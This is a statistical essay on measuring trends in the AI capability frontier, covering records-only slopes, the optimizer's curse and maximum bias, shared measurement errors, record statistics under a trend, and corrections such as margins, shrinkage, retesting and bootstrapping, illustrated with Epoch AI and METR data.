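A gap of 2.5 points was weak evidence that progress was slowing. The line passes through the middle of the records, so the standing record is usually below the line by the time a new model beats it. The gap had been at least as large just before o1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro came out. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for that day, 161.7 to 170.5, doesn't show whether progress was slowing either, because it doesn't predict how long the wait for a new record should be.

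The models just below the record were still improving, which a series of only record-setting models would not show. Between 9 June and 24 July, the third-best score rose from 158.67 to 161.59 with the arrival of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

The pause ended on 1 September with a new record of about 165. Two days later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set another of about 167, nearly two points above the line. A week earlier, the line had been well above the best available model. Adding both scores to the 13 records raises the slope from 14.2 to about 14.4, but this is a rough figure because the new scores come from a later edition of the data.

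A longer pause would have exposed the weakness of the method. If no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 for a full year, the records-only slope would still have been 14.2 points a year in June 2027, while the slope of the daily maximum, extended to the same date, would have dropped to 10.8. Interpolation would not have reflected the pause until the next record arrived, because it draws lines between records.

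Anyone using a records-only slope to describe current progress should also state how long the latest record has stood. The daily maximum should run to the date of the data rather than stop at the last record. Extending it over the 79 days to 27 August 2026 lowered its slope only from 14.7 to 14.5, which is consistent with an ordinary gap between records.

### The frontier of what?

So far, the frontier has meant the highest capability score, but the same procedure works for any quantity. A model can hold the record for low price, small size or efficient training without being the most capable. The choice of quantity affects the trend's slope even when the models come from the same table.

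Ho and colleagues show this with algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. They model a system's capability as

C_m = k · log F_m + b_m

Here F_m is the amount of computation used to train model m, and k is the capability gained from each unit increase in the logarithm of F_m. They call the remainder, b_m, algorithmic quality. A model has a high b_m if it is more capable than expected from its training computation.

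They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and took the average, 0.168 in the paper's raw capability units. With this value, ten times as much computation raises capability by 0.39 units. A model that used a tenth of the record holder's computation and scored 0.2 units lower therefore has a higher b than the record holder. It could be on the frontier of algorithmic quality but not on the capability frontier.

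Among the models on the capability frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Ho and colleagues then built another frontier from the models with the highest b at each date. Along this frontier, the computation needed fell by a factor of about 9 a year. The two rates differ partly because b has to rise with every new entry here, while a model can set a capability record with a lower b than the previous record-holder if its developer used much more computation to train it.

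Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 1 to 50 for the capability frontier and 3 to 40 for the quality frontier. Much of this uncertainty comes from k, which affects both. Using the original LLaMA family alone gives a factor of 5 for the capability frontier and 8 for the quality frontier. LLaMA 2 gives 4 for both, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20 and 30. The quality frontier is at least as fast in every case, but the choice of family changes the estimates more than the choice of frontier does.

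The factor of 6 describes how efficiency improved among the most capable models of their time. The factor of 9 describes how quickly the best training methods improved, including those used in models that were never the most capable. The second figure is more relevant to a developer with a fixed amount of computing power who can adopt the best methods available.

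## Why the best of many noisy scores is too high, and when that changes the slope

A frontier series describes the best models, so it keeps the highest scores and drops the rest. Some people call this biased, which can mean two things. One is that the best model is better than a typical one. In the second quarter of 2026, the best new model, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.48, while the median new model scored 150.7. This gap is real, but leaving out typical models doesn't bias a series about the best ones.

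The complaint may also mean that the highest measured score is, on average, above the true ability of the model that got it. This error, called the maximum bias, comes from measurement error and would exist even if all the models were equally good. A model's "true ability" here means the score it would get on an unlimited number of benchmarks of the same kind.

### Ability plus error

Write the measured score of model i as

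Y_i = C_i + e_i

Here C_i is the model's true ability and e_i is the error, which is positive for a lucky model and negative for an unlucky one. Suppose each model's error averages zero, so that no score is biased on its own. An analyst who picks the highest score still tends to overestimate that model's ability, because a lucky model is more likely to have the highest score.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and illustrated it with a simple example, which *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces. In a version with AI models, two models both have a true ability of 150, and each is equally likely to score 148 or 152. The higher score is 152 unless both models score 148, so it is 152 three times out of four. The higher score therefore averages 151, one point above either model's true ability.

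With normally distributed errors of standard deviation s, the case of two equally able models still has an exact answer. The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them:

max(Y_1, Y_2) = (Y_1 + Y_2)/2 + |Y_1 − Y_2|/2

The average of the two scores has no bias. Their difference is normal with standard deviation s√2, so its expected absolute value is s√2 · √(2/π). The higher score is above the average by half the difference, so its expected bias is s/√π, or about 0.56s.

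For n equally able models with independent errors, the chance that every error is below x is Φ(x/s)^n, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected value of the largest error is therefore s · m_n, with

m_n = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the normal density. A computer can evaluate this integral for any n. A common approximation for large n is s√(2 ln n).

| Equally able models | Expected excess | Approximation |
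|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 1.18s |
| 5 | 1.16s | 1.79s |
| 10 | 1.54s | 2.15s |
| 30 | 2.04s | 2.61s |
| 100 | 2.51s | 3.03s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | 3.72s |

If s is 2 points, the highest score among 10 equally able models will be about 3.1 points too high on average. Going from 10 models to 100 adds only about another 2 points.

The approximation is poor for the numbers of models that matter here. It is more than twice the right answer for two models, 39% too high for ten and still 15% too high for a thousand. It is better to treat it as an upper limit, which takes only a few steps to prove. For any positive number λ,

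exp(λ · E[max e]) ≤ E[exp(λ · max e)] ≤ Σ E[exp(λ e_i)] = n · exp(λ²s²/2)

Taking logarithms gives E[max e] ≤ (ln n)/λ + λs²/2. The right side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln n)/s, which gives E[max e] ≤ s√(2 ln n). This bound also holds for correlated errors, because the proof doesn't require independence. It does require normal errors, so the excess can be larger if a few models have very large errors, for instance because benchmark answers leaked into their training data.

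### Rivals of unequal ability

Real models differ in ability, which makes the bias smaller but doesn't remove it. Let "top" be the model with the highest measured score and "best" the model with the highest true ability. They may or may not be the same model. Ben-Haim gives a short proof:

Y_top − C_top ≥ Y_top − C_best ≥ Y_best − C_best

The left inequality holds because C_best is at least C_top, and the right one holds because Y_top is at least Y_best. The last quantity is the error of one fixed model, so it averages zero. The other two are at least as large, so they average zero or more.

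The chain contains two kinds of excess. The maximum bias, Y_top − C_top, is the top score minus its holder's own ability, while Y_top − C_best is the top score minus the best ability available. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) study the same problem in experiments that compare several treatments. They point out that the two excesses differ by C_best − C_top, which decision theorists call regret, the loss from choosing the wrong option.

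Someone who quotes the score of a named model should worry about the excess over that model's own ability. The frontier trend needs only the level of the best ability at each date, so the smaller excess is the relevant one. The difference is substantial even with three models:

| Gap between neighbouring models | Chance that the top score belongs to the best model | Excess over the holder's ability | Excess over the best ability |
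|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85s | 0.85s |
| 1s | 73% | 0.54s | 0.22s |
| 2s | 92% | 0.21s | 0.05s |
| 3s | 98% | 0.07s | 0.01s |

The figures for the holder's ability come from *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). Their original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of one standard deviation and 0.05 for a gap of two, which they later attributed to a simulation error. These values equal the top score's excess over the best ability, so the simulation may have compared the top score with the wrong alternative. The withdrawn figures are the ones that apply to a frontier trend.

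The formula for equally able models is therefore a worst case. If three models are spaced 4 points apart and s is 2, the top score averages only about 0.1 points above the true frontier.

### When the slope stays the same

A constant bias raises the fitted line without changing its slope. The least-squares slope depends on each score's distance from the average score. If every score is 2 points too high, the average is also 2 points too high, and the distances don't change.

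If the bias B(t) changes over time, the expected slope is

measured slope = true slope + slope of B(t)

A bias that changes steadily from B_0 to B_1 over T years adds (B_1 − B_0)/T to the estimated slope. The error in the estimated rate of progress therefore depends on how much the bias changes, not on how large it is.

The following examples use an invented history in which the true trend is known. Developers release models on nine dates, three months apart. The best true ability starts at 130 and rises by 3.5 points each quarter, or 14 points a year.

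### More close rivals

Suppose two equally able models compete for the top score at the start and ten compete two years later, with s = 2 throughout. The bias grows from 1.13 points to 3.08, an average of 0.98 points a year. If one more model joins each quarter, the bias adds slightly less to the slope of a least-squares line through the nine best scores, 0.91 points a year, because the first few extra models raise the bias most. The measured slope would be about 14.9 instead of 14.

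Further growth in the field has less effect. Going from 10 rivals to 20 over another two years would add only about 0.3 points a year.

This requires more models near the top, because a model 10 points below the record has almost no chance of taking it through luck. On the 13 days when Epoch AI's table gained a new reasoning record, the number of models within two points of the top score, including the record holder, was 2, 1, 2, 2, 4, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 1 and 2. Some of these counts may be too low, because a lucky record appears further ahead of its rivals than it really is. But they show no upward trend, so a growing number of models near the top is unlikely to have steepened Epoch's slope much.

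Counting rivals over a wider range of scores would exaggerate the problem. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 of each other in the study's raw units, or roughly 5 ECI points. With an error of around 1 point, the models at the bottom of that group had almost no chance of getting the top score by luck.

### Errors that shrink or grow

The measured slope is lower when scores become more accurate over time. With five equally able models on each date, if the error falls steadily from 3 points to 1, the bias in the best score falls from 3.5 points to 1.2. This makes the measured slope 12.8 points a year instead of 14.

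The uncertainty in Epoch AI's scores fell and then rose. Dividing the width of each 90% interval by 3.29, which assumes a normal distribution, gives a standard deviation s of about 2.8 for GPT-4, 1.0 for o3 and 2.0 for Claude Fable 5. If two equally able models were competing at each point, the best score would be too high by an average of 1.6, 0.5 and 1.1 points. This changing bias would lower the slope by about 0.5 points a year up to April 2025 and raise it by about the same amount afterwards.

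Changing errors could therefore make progress appear to speed up by about 1 point a year. That is small compared with the difference between Epoch's 6 points a year for the older kind of model and 14 for reasoning models. The 1-point figure is also probably too high, because the models share part of the error behind those intervals.

### A lucky early record

A single large error can matter more than the average bias. To isolate its effect, suppose each of the nine dates has one model and every score is exact except one, which is 6 points too high.

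| Lucky model | Its score | Records it blocks | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 136 instead of 130 | 1 | 11.9 |
| Fifth | 150 instead of 144 | 1 | 14.1 |
| Ninth | 164 instead of 158 | 0 | 15.6 |

The first model's score of 136 stands as the record for six months. The second model is actually better than the first but scores only 133.5, so the series starts too high and stays flat until the third model scores 137. In general, an upward error of e points delays the next record until the true frontier has risen by e, which takes e/b years at a pace of b points a year. If the error is 6 points and the pace is 14 points a year, that takes about five months.

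The lucky fifth model also keeps a later model from setting a record, but this hardly changes the slope because the fifth model is so close to the middle. A lucky latest record makes the line too steep, so refitting a trend on the day a surprising score comes out is especially risky.

If the fifth model instead scores 6 points too low, it falls below the fourth and drops out of the record list. The remaining eight records still lie on the true line, so the slope is exactly 14. A records-only series therefore tends to discard unlucky scores and keep lucky ones.

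### Errors that models share

So far each model's error has been independent of the others. But if the same benchmarks suit every model, all the scores rise together and no model gains an advantage. In the example with scores of 148 and 152, perfectly correlated errors would make both scores 152 half the time and 148 the other half. The higher score would then average 150, the true value, so there would be no bias.

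Partial correlation has a partial effect. Suppose a fraction ρ of the error variance is shared and the rest is independent. The shared part moves every score equally, and only the independent part helps decide which model comes first. For equally able models, the maximum bias becomes

s · m_n · √(1 − ρ)

When three quarters of the variance is shared, the bias is half as large.

This helps METR's series because the errors in its time horizons are highly correlated between models, as Kwa and colleagues note. If METR's rough error of a factor of two in each direction is a 95% interval, s is about half a doubling. For two models with equal true horizons, the longer estimate would then be about 22% too long on average if the errors were independent, and about 10% too long if three quarters of the variance were shared. METR hasn't published the shared fraction, so the second figure is only an illustration.

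The width of an error bar is a poor guide to the bias from taking the highest score. The newest top models in Epoch AI's table have wide intervals, and their scores are far from those of the two models whose scores Epoch fixes. Part of the extra width is therefore probably uncertainty about the scale, which affects all the newest top models in much the same way.

A shared error can still change the slope if it varies with the date or the level of ability. For example, Epoch's index fixes GPT-5 at 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If GPT-5's test results were inflated by luck, and the true gap was only 95% as large as the measured one, then every slope on the index is about 5% too low. The 14 points a year would be 14.7 on a correct scale.

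Models from one developer may also share errors that other models don't. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than expected from their general scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. The mix of benchmarks can therefore favour a whole family of models. If ten equally able models come from three developers and each developer's models share all their errors, the bias is 0.85s, the same as for three models with independent errors, instead of the 1.54s for ten.

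### Records in a series with a trend

A record has to beat all earlier models, not only the ones released that day. Mathematicians have studied this problem with a model that Ballerini and Resnick introduced in 1985 to describe sports records in improving populations. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, write it as

X_n = Y_n + c · n

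X_n is the n-th result, c is the steady improvement per result, and the Y_n are independent random values from one distribution. This model can be used to study the upward bias in the best score only if the Y_n are measurement error alone. That assumption fits a sequence of flagship models better than a full table of scores, where most of the scatter comes from real differences between large and small models.

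If c is zero, each of the first n results is equally likely to be the highest, so the n-th result has a 1/n chance of being a record. A hundred equally able models would produce about 5.2 records on average, counting the first model. With s = 2, the last record would be about 5 points above the models' true ability, so a plot of only the records would look like progress.

But records set by luck alone become rarer as more models are released. The tenth model has a 10% chance of setting a record by luck and the hundredth 1%, so the waits between records grow longer. In Epoch's reasoning series, the waits shortened from about 100 days to about 40, which would be very unlikely without real progress.

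With a positive trend, the chance of a record settles at a constant level above zero, as Ballerini and Resnick proved for any error distribution with a finite mean. The same reasoning shows what happens to the slope. After n results, the amount by which the running maximum exceeds the current true ability is

max over i from 0 to n−1 of (Y_{n−i} − c · i)

A result from i releases ago is now at a disadvantage of c · i, so old results soon stop affecting the maximum. The distribution of the excess then stabilizes, and its average becomes constant. The running maximum therefore rises at the true rate in a long series if progress, measurement error and the flow of releases are steady.

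The Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the normal, allows an exact calculation. If β is its scale, Franke and colleagues give the chance of a record as

p_n = (1 − e^(−c/β)) / (1 − e^(−nc/β))

For the running maximum, the same formula gives an expected excess over the true line of −β · ln p_n, so the bias is larger when records are rarer.

Suppose there are 14 flagship releases a year, each 1 point better than the one before, and s is 2, which makes β about 1.56. In the long run, 47% of releases set records, and the running maximum is about 1.2 points too high. This bias is zero for the first model and reaches 1.1 points by the fifth. The early rise adds about 0.2 points a year to a slope fitted over two years.

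If developers then doubled their releases to 28 a year while ability kept rising at 14 points a year, only 27% would be records and the bias would grow to about 2.0 points. If that growth were spread over two years, it would add about 0.4 points a year to the measured slope. More frequent releases have the same kind of effect as more close rivals, because there are more chances for a lucky score before real progress overtakes recent models.

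For normal errors, Franke and colleagues have approximations for trends much smaller or much larger than the error, but no general method for trends in between. AI flagships fall in between, because the mainline releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind improved by roughly 1 point each, and s is between about 1 and 3.

Records in a series with a trend are usually not independent. In simulations with several error distributions, Franke and colleagues found that a record made another one immediately afterwards less likely. Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011), in *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables*, found positive and negative correlations, depending on the distribution. Standard errors that treat records as independent don't account for these correlations.

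### Correcting for the optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler were writing about decisions, such as choosing the project with the highest estimated value. Someone who regularly picks the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. Their remedy is to combine every estimate with a prior expectation. If that expectation is μ, with standard deviation τ, the corrected score is

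μ + (Y − μ) · τ² / (τ² + s²)

Suppose an analyst expects a new model to score 160, give or take 2 points, and it scores 164 with s = 2. The corrected score is 162. A less reliable score would be corrected further towards the expectation.

Ben-Haim reports Smith and Winkler's proof that choosing the highest corrected score removes the expected disappointment, but asks where the prior distributions should come from. One answer is to estimate them from the whole set of results, using hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did a similar paper a year later.

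Using the fitted line as the prior, the obvious choice for capability trends, is risky because it pulls each score towards a straight line and makes progress look steadier than the data show. It can also hide a real acceleration by pulling the first models above the old line back towards it. An analyst testing for a change of pace needs a prior that doesn't assume a constant pace.

Another method, cross-fitting, uses one part of the data to pick the winner and the rest to estimate its value. For a capability index, this would mean finding the top model with half the benchmarks and taking its score from the other half. If the errors in the two halves are independent, luck in the first half would not inflate that score. But each half contains fewer results, so both steps are noisier.

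Berman and colleagues simulated several corrections and found that none was best in every case. Cross-fitting reduced bias most when the treatments were similar, while the uncorrected estimate did best when they were far apart. This matches the three-model table, where large gaps leave almost no bias to correct. They simulated experiments on people, so their exact cut-offs don't apply to AI benchmarks.

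### A simulation with a known slope

A short simulation can check these calculations and handle the cases that have no formula. It uses the same invented history, with a true slope of 14 points a year.

1. Set nine release dates three months apart, with a best true ability of 130 + 14t.
2. Release n models on each date. Make them equally able at first, then try gaps of 1 or 2 points between them.
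3. Add a shared error, drawn once for the whole history, and an independent error for each model.
4. Extract the records and fit a line to them. Also fit lines to the best score on each date and to the daily maximum.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times with new errors. Save the average slope, the spread of the slopes, the number of records and both kinds of excess.

For equally able models, the expected slope of the best score on each date follows from the values of m_n:

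| Setting | Expected slope |
|---|---|
| No error | 14.0 |
| 5 models on each date, s = 2 | 14.0 |
| 2 models rising to 10, s = 2 | 14.9 |
| 2 models rising to 10, s = 2, three quarters of the variance shared | 14.5 |
| 5 models on each date, s falling from 3 to 1 | 12.8 |

With 10,000 repetitions, the average slope should be within a few hundredths of these values. A larger difference would point to a mistake in the program.

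Counting the records is another check. With one model per date and s = 2, the trend is 1.75 standard deviations per release. In the large-trend approximation of Franke and colleagues, a release fails to set a record mainly when the one just before it scored higher, which happens about 11% of the time.

Finding the records-only slope requires running the simulation, because the number of records varies from run to run and a lucky score changes which later models enter the fit. Simulation is also necessary for the daily maximum, for models with unequal abilities, and for errors that are usually small but occasionally very large.

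The bias is hard to detect in practice because the slope varies so much from run to run. When the number of models rises from 2 to 10, the bias in the slope of the best scores is 0.9 points a year, and the slope's standard deviation across runs is about 0.7. An analyst has only one real history and could not detect a bias of that size from its slope alone.

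## Finding and handling records that may be measurement error

Three of the 13 reasoning records in Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 have leads of less than one point: 0.45 for o3-pro over o3, 0.29 for GPT-5 Pro over GPT-5, and 0.77 for Claude Fable 5 over GPT-5.5 Pro. Typical errors on the index are one to two points, so any of the three may be in the series only by luck.

### The uncertainty of a difference

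Whether a record is real depends on the error in the difference between the new score and the previous best. This error is easiest to find for GPT-5 Pro because Epoch fixes GPT-5's score at 150, so GPT-5 Pro's 90% interval, 148.88 to 152.47, already reflects the error in the difference. GPT-5 Pro leads by 0.29 points, with a 90% interval from −1.12 to +2.47. If the error is roughly normal, the scores alone imply about a 60% chance that GPT-5 Pro is the better model.

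For most pairs of models, both scores are uncertain, and the table shows an interval for each. The common shortcut of calling two models tied if their intervals overlap is too strict. Suppose the scores have independent errors, each with standard deviation s. Each 90% interval extends 1.645s to either side, so the two overlap until the scores are 3.29s apart. But the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of s√2, so its 90% interval excludes zero once they are 2.33s apart.

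Shared errors make the shortcut worse. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the variance of the difference is

s_diff² = s_1² + s_2² − 2ρ · s_1 · s_2

GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.16 points higher than GPT-5.4 Pro, but their published intervals overlap by more than two points. How secure the record is depends on how correlated the errors in the two scores are, which the intervals don't show. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the lead runs from −0.8 to 7.1, so the order is in doubt. If their correlation is 0.75, the interval runs from 1.2 to 5.2, and the record is fairly secure.

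Some evidence suggests that the shared part is large. In an edition from mid-2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 its own interval, 147.33 to 156.34, and GPT-5 Pro had almost the same one, 147.41 to 157.34. If the errors were independent, the interval for the difference between the two models would be about 13 points wide. The September interval, which is for GPT-5 Pro relative to GPT-5, is 3.6 points wide. The comparison is rough because the two editions use different data, but most of the error in the earlier intervals must have affected both models alike.

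If all the errors in the September table were independent, only three of the 13 records would have a lead whose 90% interval excludes zero: o1-mini, o1 and Gemini 3 Pro. With a correlation of 0.75 between the scores that Epoch doesn't fix, the number rises to eight. The intervals for the other five records, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Fable 5, still include zero. GPT-5 is among them despite its 2.5-point lead because the interval for o3-pro, the model it beat, reaches 151.30, above GPT-5's own score.

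An analyst with the underlying samples can subtract one model's score from the other's within each sample to get the distribution of the difference, without guessing the correlation. Epoch's September intervals come from 500 resampled versions of the index, and its current method produces a large set of plausible scores for every model. METR bootstraps each model separately, so its published intervals can't be combined in this way. Comparing two time horizons properly would mean repeatedly drawing one set of tasks and refitting both models to it.

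### Records that change between editions

Comparing editions of the same index is another way to find doubtful records. Epoch refits all the scores together when new data arrive, and three recent models have gained or lost record status between editions.

| Model | Lead over the best earlier model, December 2025 | Mid-2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −1.96 | +0.32 | +0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | +0.83 | −0.09 |
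| Claude Fable 5 | – | −0.29 | +0.77 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.2 Pro in the mid-2026 edition and just below it in September. In the earlier edition, it counted as a record only under a rule that allows two records on the same day, because GPT-5.3 Codex came out that day with a slightly higher score. Claude Fable 5 changed status more than once. ProPakistani reported it as the new leader, at 161 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, while the mid-2026 table still had GPT-5.5 Pro in the lead.

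GPT-5.2's score changed the most, rising from 152.03 in the December edition, which was used in Epoch AI's earlier analysis of acceleration, to 153.31 by September. Gemini 3 Pro, which held the record in the December edition, fell from 153.99 to 153.06 over the same period. Maximum bias would lead us to expect the leader's score to fall, but GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in the mid-2026 edition, had gained 0.42 points by September.

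The December edition also contains a record that probably results from a dating error. It lists Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a score of 132.32 and a date of 24 May 2024. The September table lists two versions, one from May 2024 that scored 127.17 and one from September 2024 that scored 132.69. The December entry seems to combine the later version's score with the earlier version's date. This made it a record and prevented Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated June 2024 with a score of 130.00, from counting as one. In the December data, a line through the records from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro rises 15.3 points a year. Replacing Gemini 1.5 Pro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet increases the slope to 16.3 points a year.

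The December edition has 13 records between March 2023 and December 2025, and the September edition has 14. Twelve are in both. The September edition removes Gemini 1.5 Pro from the records and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also adds GPT-5.2 Pro, because the December edition had no score for that model.

Changes in the scores can change the slope even when the list of records stays the same. The December and September editions have the same eight reasoning records from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, but the slope through them is 13.5 points a year with the December scores and 12.6 with the September scores. For ten of the later records (all 13 except o1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro), the slope is 12.8 with the mid-2026 scores and 13.6 with the September scores. Leaving out Claude Fable 5, which wasn't a record in the mid-2026 edition, still gives 12.8 with the mid-2026 scores. To judge how far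 to trust a slope, an analyst should refit it on an older edition as well as check which models are on the list.

### Selection before a score is published

Even a single published score can have the upward bias that comes from taking a maximum, if the developer tested many variants of a model and published only the highest result.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The paper analysed about two million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers, and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average.

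They also found that developers had very unequal access to the site's data. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In their experiments, training on more of this data improved results on the site's kind of question by up to 112% in relative terms. This is a different problem from luck, because the gain would persist in a retest on the same kind of question.

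The site's operators disputed several of the findings. They said that every developer could test models privately, and that they had not treated one company unfairly just because another chose to submit more variants. Earlier that month they had promised to revise their rules, after Meta's highly ranked Llama 4 entry turned out to be a version customised for human preferences rather than the model Meta had released.

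Fairness between companies is a separate issue from bias in a trend. The chosen variant may lead partly because it is better, and if the developer releases it, that part of the lead belongs in the series. Only the part that came from luck is an error, and new votes on the released model will gradually remove it if the site excludes the votes used to choose the variant.

Epoch's index requires results between 0 and 1, which excludes leaderboards with chess-style ratings, so this problem doesn't affect it directly. But it uses results that developers report about their own models, and Epoch AI acknowledges that companies might cherry-pick them. To reduce this bias, it runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish both favorable and unfavorable results. Some bias remains, because a new model can enter the index with as few as four usable results.

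Repeating a test reduces random error. Epoch AI ran most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, which cuts the random error in a model's average score to a quarter of that in a single run. Repetition can't correct for a prompt or setting that suits one model better than another. Epoch attributes some gaps between its results and other people's to such settings, which testers often don't report.

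### Record holders at the edge of a test

Some errors mainly affect the newest record holder. Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon METR had measured by March 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR recalculated it using only tasks it had never made public, the horizon fell by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes. For other models, the result generally stayed within 5% to 10% of the original, and some did better on the private tasks alone.

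Almost all of the drop came from a few public tasks in machine-learning research. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can affect one model's horizon. At a doubling time of 131 days, the difference between the two horizon estimates equals about three months of progress.

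Task lengths also have a maximum bias, because the tasks that appear longest are more likely to be ones where the human tester was unusually slow. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts by its testers are within a factor of three of a task's true length. The bias inflates the horizons of the strongest models, which depend most on the longest tasks. One rough correction lowers frontier horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

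An overestimate that barely affects older models makes the measured trend too steep. If the overestimate grew steadily from zero to 30% of the measured horizon over three years, a measured doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true doubling time of about 140 days.

### Margins, weights and shrinkage

The simplest way to exclude doubtful records is to require each new record to beat the last accepted one by a minimum margin. If models were compared with the highest score so far, accepted or not, a series of small real gains would never count. Margins of one, two or three points hardly change the slope. The two- and three-point margins leave eight and seven records respectively, and both give a slope of 14.2 points a year.

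However, requiring a new record to beat the old one by a set margin makes the choice of frontier models arbitrary. GPT-5 fails a three-point rule because it scored 2.94 points above o3. GPT-5 Pro then becomes the record two months later, although its score is almost the same as GPT-5's. A margin also favours models whose scores are too high because of measurement error.

The choice matters more for claims about how long models keep their lead. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's 352 days at the top by scoring 0.32 points more, and the 90% interval for GPT-4 is more than nine points wide. If a new record had to beat the old one by one point, GPT-4's lead would have lasted 392 days, until GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Epoch applies no threshold and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

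Weighting each record by its precision avoids a hard cutoff. The usual weight is 1/s², but this fails on Epoch's index because GPT-5 has no error and would get infinite weight. The line would have to pass exactly through it. Adding the real scatter of models around the trend, with standard deviation σ, gives a usable weight:

w = 1 / (s² + σ²)

If σ is 1 point, the weighted slope is 13.7 points a year. GPT-5 still gets nearly five times the weight of Claude Fable 5, largely because Epoch chose GPT-5 as a fixed point of the scale. Precision weighting suits a series whose errors are independent and don't depend on distance from a fixed point, so it is hard to justify here.

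Shrinkage, Smith and Winkler's remedy of moving a score part of the way towards an expected value, is useful for judging one model. But shrinkage towards the fitted line can't correct that line's slope. If every record keeps the same fraction k of its distance from the line, the new scores are

new score = a + b·t + k·e

Moving every score the same fraction of the way towards a least-squares line and then refitting gives exactly the same intercept and slope, because the residuals have no linear relationship with date. The points now lie closer to the line, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is. If the scores' errors differ between models, the fraction would differ too, and the slope could then move towards the trend in the more precise scores.

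### Retesting and dropping records

A retest on new questions is the best check on a single record because it brings in new evidence. The tester should retest the runner-up too, because retesting only the record holder will tend to remove the good luck from its score and leave any bad luck in the runner-up's score uncorrected. The most useful questions are ones the models get right about half the time, since, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, the error in a capability estimate depends on where the model falls on the benchmark's curve.

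Retesting is slow and expensive, and it is impossible once a developer has withdrawn the model. METR's comparison of private with public tasks costs less because it reuses existing results. It can reveal a dependence on leaked or unusual tasks, but using fewer tasks makes the estimate noisier.

Dropping one record at a time takes almost no work. An analyst can delete the record from the list, or remove the model from the whole table and extract the records again, which lets other models take its place.

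| Model removed | Slope if struck from the list | Slope after extracting again | New records |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 13.9 | 14.4 | o1-preview |
| o1 | 14.6 | 15.3 | DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| o3-pro | 14.2 | 14.2 | none |
| GPT-5 Pro | 14.2 | 14.2 | none |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 13.8 | 13.6 | GPT-5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.0 | 14.0 | none |

The two weakest records, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, hardly affect the slope because they are near the middle of the period. The most influential is o1, whose six-point lead is beyond serious doubt. Removing o1 and extracting the records again adds three lower records in early 2025, which pull down the early part of the line and make it steeper. This is a reason to check how sensitive the trend is to o1, but not to leave o1 out.

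The better test of a score that might be wrong is to remove it and extract the series again, because the series would have contained different models without it. Removing one model at a time can still miss an error that affects several models, as when a benchmark favours one company's whole model family.

### What a bootstrap of the frontier can show

How to interpret a bootstrap result depends on what the analyst resamples, and Epoch's December analysis used two methods. The first drew 2,000 samples of 17, with replacement, from the analysis's 17 records. Some records appear more than once in a sample, and on average about 36% are missing.

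This procedure shows how much a conclusion about these 17 points depends on a few of them. It takes the list of records as given, so a model that narrowly missed a record can't replace one that may have set it by luck. It also treats the records as independent, although each one had to beat those before it.

Epoch also resampled the dataset and identified the records afresh in each sample. If the sampled rows are models, o1 is missing from about 37% of the samples, and weaker models then become records, as in the table above. This addresses the broader question of how different the trend might have been if companies had released, or Epoch had scored, a somewhat different set of models. Resampling has its own bias. A resampled table contains only models from the original, so its highest score on any date can be lower than the original's but never higher.

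To account for measurement error, an analyst has to vary the scores themselves. Epoch did this in its September analysis, computing a frontier trend for each of its 500 versions of the index. Identifying the records separately in each version also shows how often a given model is a record, which is more informative than a yes or no. If an analyst instead keeps the published list of 13 records and varies only their scores, the interval for the slope leaves out the uncertainty about which models belong on the list.

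Even this method doesn't remove maximum bias, because the altered scores are centred on the measured ones, including any luck they contain. Suppose two models have a true ability of 150, with independent errors of 2 points, and score 151 and 149. The measured frontier is 1 point too high. A bootstrap varies the first score around 151 and the second around 149, then takes the higher of the two in each sample. That higher score averages 151.4, which is further from the true value of 150 than the measured frontier was.

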